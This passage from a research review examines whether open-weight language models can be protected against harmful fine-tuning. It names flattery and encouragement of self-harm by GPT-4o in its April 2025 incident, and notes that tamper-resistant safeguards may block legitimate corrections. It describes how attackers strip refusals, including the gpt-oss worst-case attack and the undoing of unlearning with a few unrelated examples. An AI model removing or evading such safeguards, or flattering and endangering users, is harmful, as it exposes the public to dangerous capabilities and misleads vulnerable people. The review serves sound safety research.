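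Suppose 5% of the safety prompts also appear in the task data. The responses to these prompts are refusals 90% of the time in the safety data and only 10% of the time in the task data. The divergence is then 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76, and with λ = 1 the gap is at most 0.05 × 1.76 ≈ 0.09. Halving the overlap halves this limit. With no shared prompts the limit is zero, so the model learns the task as well as it could, however much weight the user gives to safety.

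A companion theorem gives an upper bound on the loss of safety. The bound falls as λ rises and as the user's safety examples become more similar to those the developer originally used.

Both theorems give upper bounds on the damage, so they can't prove that any damage must occur. The first also identifies a case without a trade-off, but it assumes that some setting of the weights gives the task's answers to task prompts and safe answers to all other prompts. That assumption rules out the main worry, which is that the two kinds of behaviour interfere because they share weights. The theorems therefore neither prove nor refute the general argument. They also describe only the end result of training and don't cover how long it takes.

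The user can instead keep the weights within a distance ε of their original values. The safety loss then rises by at most Lε, where L is an upper bound on how steep that loss is nearby. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this constraint preserved safety better than mixing in data did, but it restricted learning more.

The experiments began with Llama-2-7B and used Orca, a collection of general instructions, as the "safety" data. As the theory predicts, giving Orca more weight made the model fit the new task less well. This decline was smallest when the new task was editing code, which has little in common with Orca, and larger for Alpaca's everyday instructions. Because Orca is not a safety dataset, these results show how a model keeps one set of general skills while learning another, but provide little evidence about refusals.

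The results on overlap still support a weaker form of the argument, that the conflict grows as the benign task gets closer to the restricted subject. The published trainability tests used film reviews and school maths, which are easy cases because they overlap much less with restricted subjects than, for example, vaccine research would on a biosecurity-restricted model.

### Releasing an ability that is already there

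The argument treats harmful fine-tuning as a kind of learning, but removing a model's refusals may require very little learning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes research which found that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model keeps, and that removing the wrapper restores the original behaviour.

Slowing down fine-tuning gives little protection when the attacker only needs to remove refusals. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2's refusals lasted five steps, so a defence that made all learning ten times slower would extend that to 50. The same slowdown would matter more if the attacker had to teach the model something new. The 10,000-step biology attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which took 17 hours, would then take about a week.

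Rosati and colleagues concluded in their RepNoise study that harmful fine-tuning uses information the model already has. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and harmful fine-tuning did not make the classifiers more accurate. But the classifiers measured only whether the model could recognise harmful requests, and a model may recognise a request for a nerve agent without knowing how to make one.

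Better evidence comes from attacks whose training data could not have taught the missing material. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, cites research that undid leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. It also cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

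### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI planned for this kind of release before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did not rely on the model's safeguards lasting. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a similar model from scratch. They then carried out the attack themselves on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

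They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, held up. The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

Training raised the model's scores much more in biology than in hacking. On a set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training with a web browser and specialist data, it scored above the experts' 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. In the hacking tests, the original model had never refused, so there were no refusals for the attack to remove. Training on 264 hacking challenges brought only a slight improvement, within the margin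 of error.

This contrast supports the distinction between releasing an ability and teaching one. Ending refusals was easy, but teaching the model to hack better was hard, even for the company that built it. An attacker may still be able to teach a model new skills. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and carry out long tasks, so more of the same training had little left to add. Browsing, which had helped with biology, was of little use in the hacking challenges.

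Even after the attack, gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3 on most of the tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, and this comparison contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The case for release therefore depended on the model's limited abilities, and current open-weight models are far more capable. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually cross the threshold. They concluded that safe releases would probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model towards certain tasks, and cited TAR, MLAC and Booster as examples.

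### Would a resistant model also resist correction?

Developers use fine-tuning to repair models as well as to extend them. A safeguard that makes a model hard to retrain could also make the model's faults hard to fix, including faults in the safeguard itself.

This matters most for open-weight models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version, as Casper and colleagues recount. By contrast, the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a corrected version, which doesn't help unless downstream developers adopt it, as Tse and colleagues point out. Users who keep the old version have to repair it themselves, usually by fine-tuning, which the defence obstructs.

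Resistance to fine-tuning could also preserve a publisher's mistakes about what counts as harmful. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lets the defender define harm, and acknowledges that any definition is contentious and may favour some groups. Gradient Immunity, for example, recognises harmful examples by their hidden states, so it might also block training that pairs a harmful prompt with a better refusal. The trainability tests of RepNoise and BECON used harmless tasks, so they don't show whether a protected model can still learn corrections to its safety behaviour.

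Even if a defence makes a model harder to teach, the model's maker can keep an unprotected copy, correct that copy and apply the defence again, which users cannot do. Tamirisa and colleagues did much the same when they retrained TAR on cleaned data.

Another answer is to control who can train the model instead of what it can learn. The 2024 paper on immunisation suggests cryptographic methods that would prevent anyone from changing the weights without authorisation. The maker could then correct the model freely while attackers could not train it at all, so selective resistance would be unnecessary. Tse and colleagues consider such methods promising in concept but note that nobody has demonstrated them on the largest models. These methods would also remove much of what people want from open weights. Casper and colleagues do not regard encrypted models, or models locked to particular hardware,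 as open-weight releases in the traditional sense.

### Prospects and costs

Casper and colleagues expect every safeguard to fail after enough fine-tuning on enough data. In their view, a defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous", and they are unsure whether even that is possible. They estimate that an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That estimate is too low for the longest attacks, but even those are cheap for a determined attacker. They are also unsure how much the search for good training data would hold an attacker back.

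They find that safeguards that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. In an extreme case, a model protected with TAR lost nearly all its ability to do school maths. This damage is present before anyone trains the model further, so the conflict is between resistance and stability. The evidence for this conflict is stronger than the evidence that resistance necessarily reduces trainability.

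Casper and colleagues still see room for improvement. Developers could train against a wider variety of attacks, run their defences for longer or start them during pre-training. They could also study models that never learned a subject, to find out what a protected model should look like inside. But methods applied after pre-training may have fundamental limits.

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the ten most-downloaded families of language models released in 2025. They found no mention of training for tamper resistance, and only gpt-oss came with results from fine-tuning attacks. They think companies have weak incentives to develop such safeguards, and that researchers may see the work as risky, with limited rewards, because enough tampering will defeat any safeguard.
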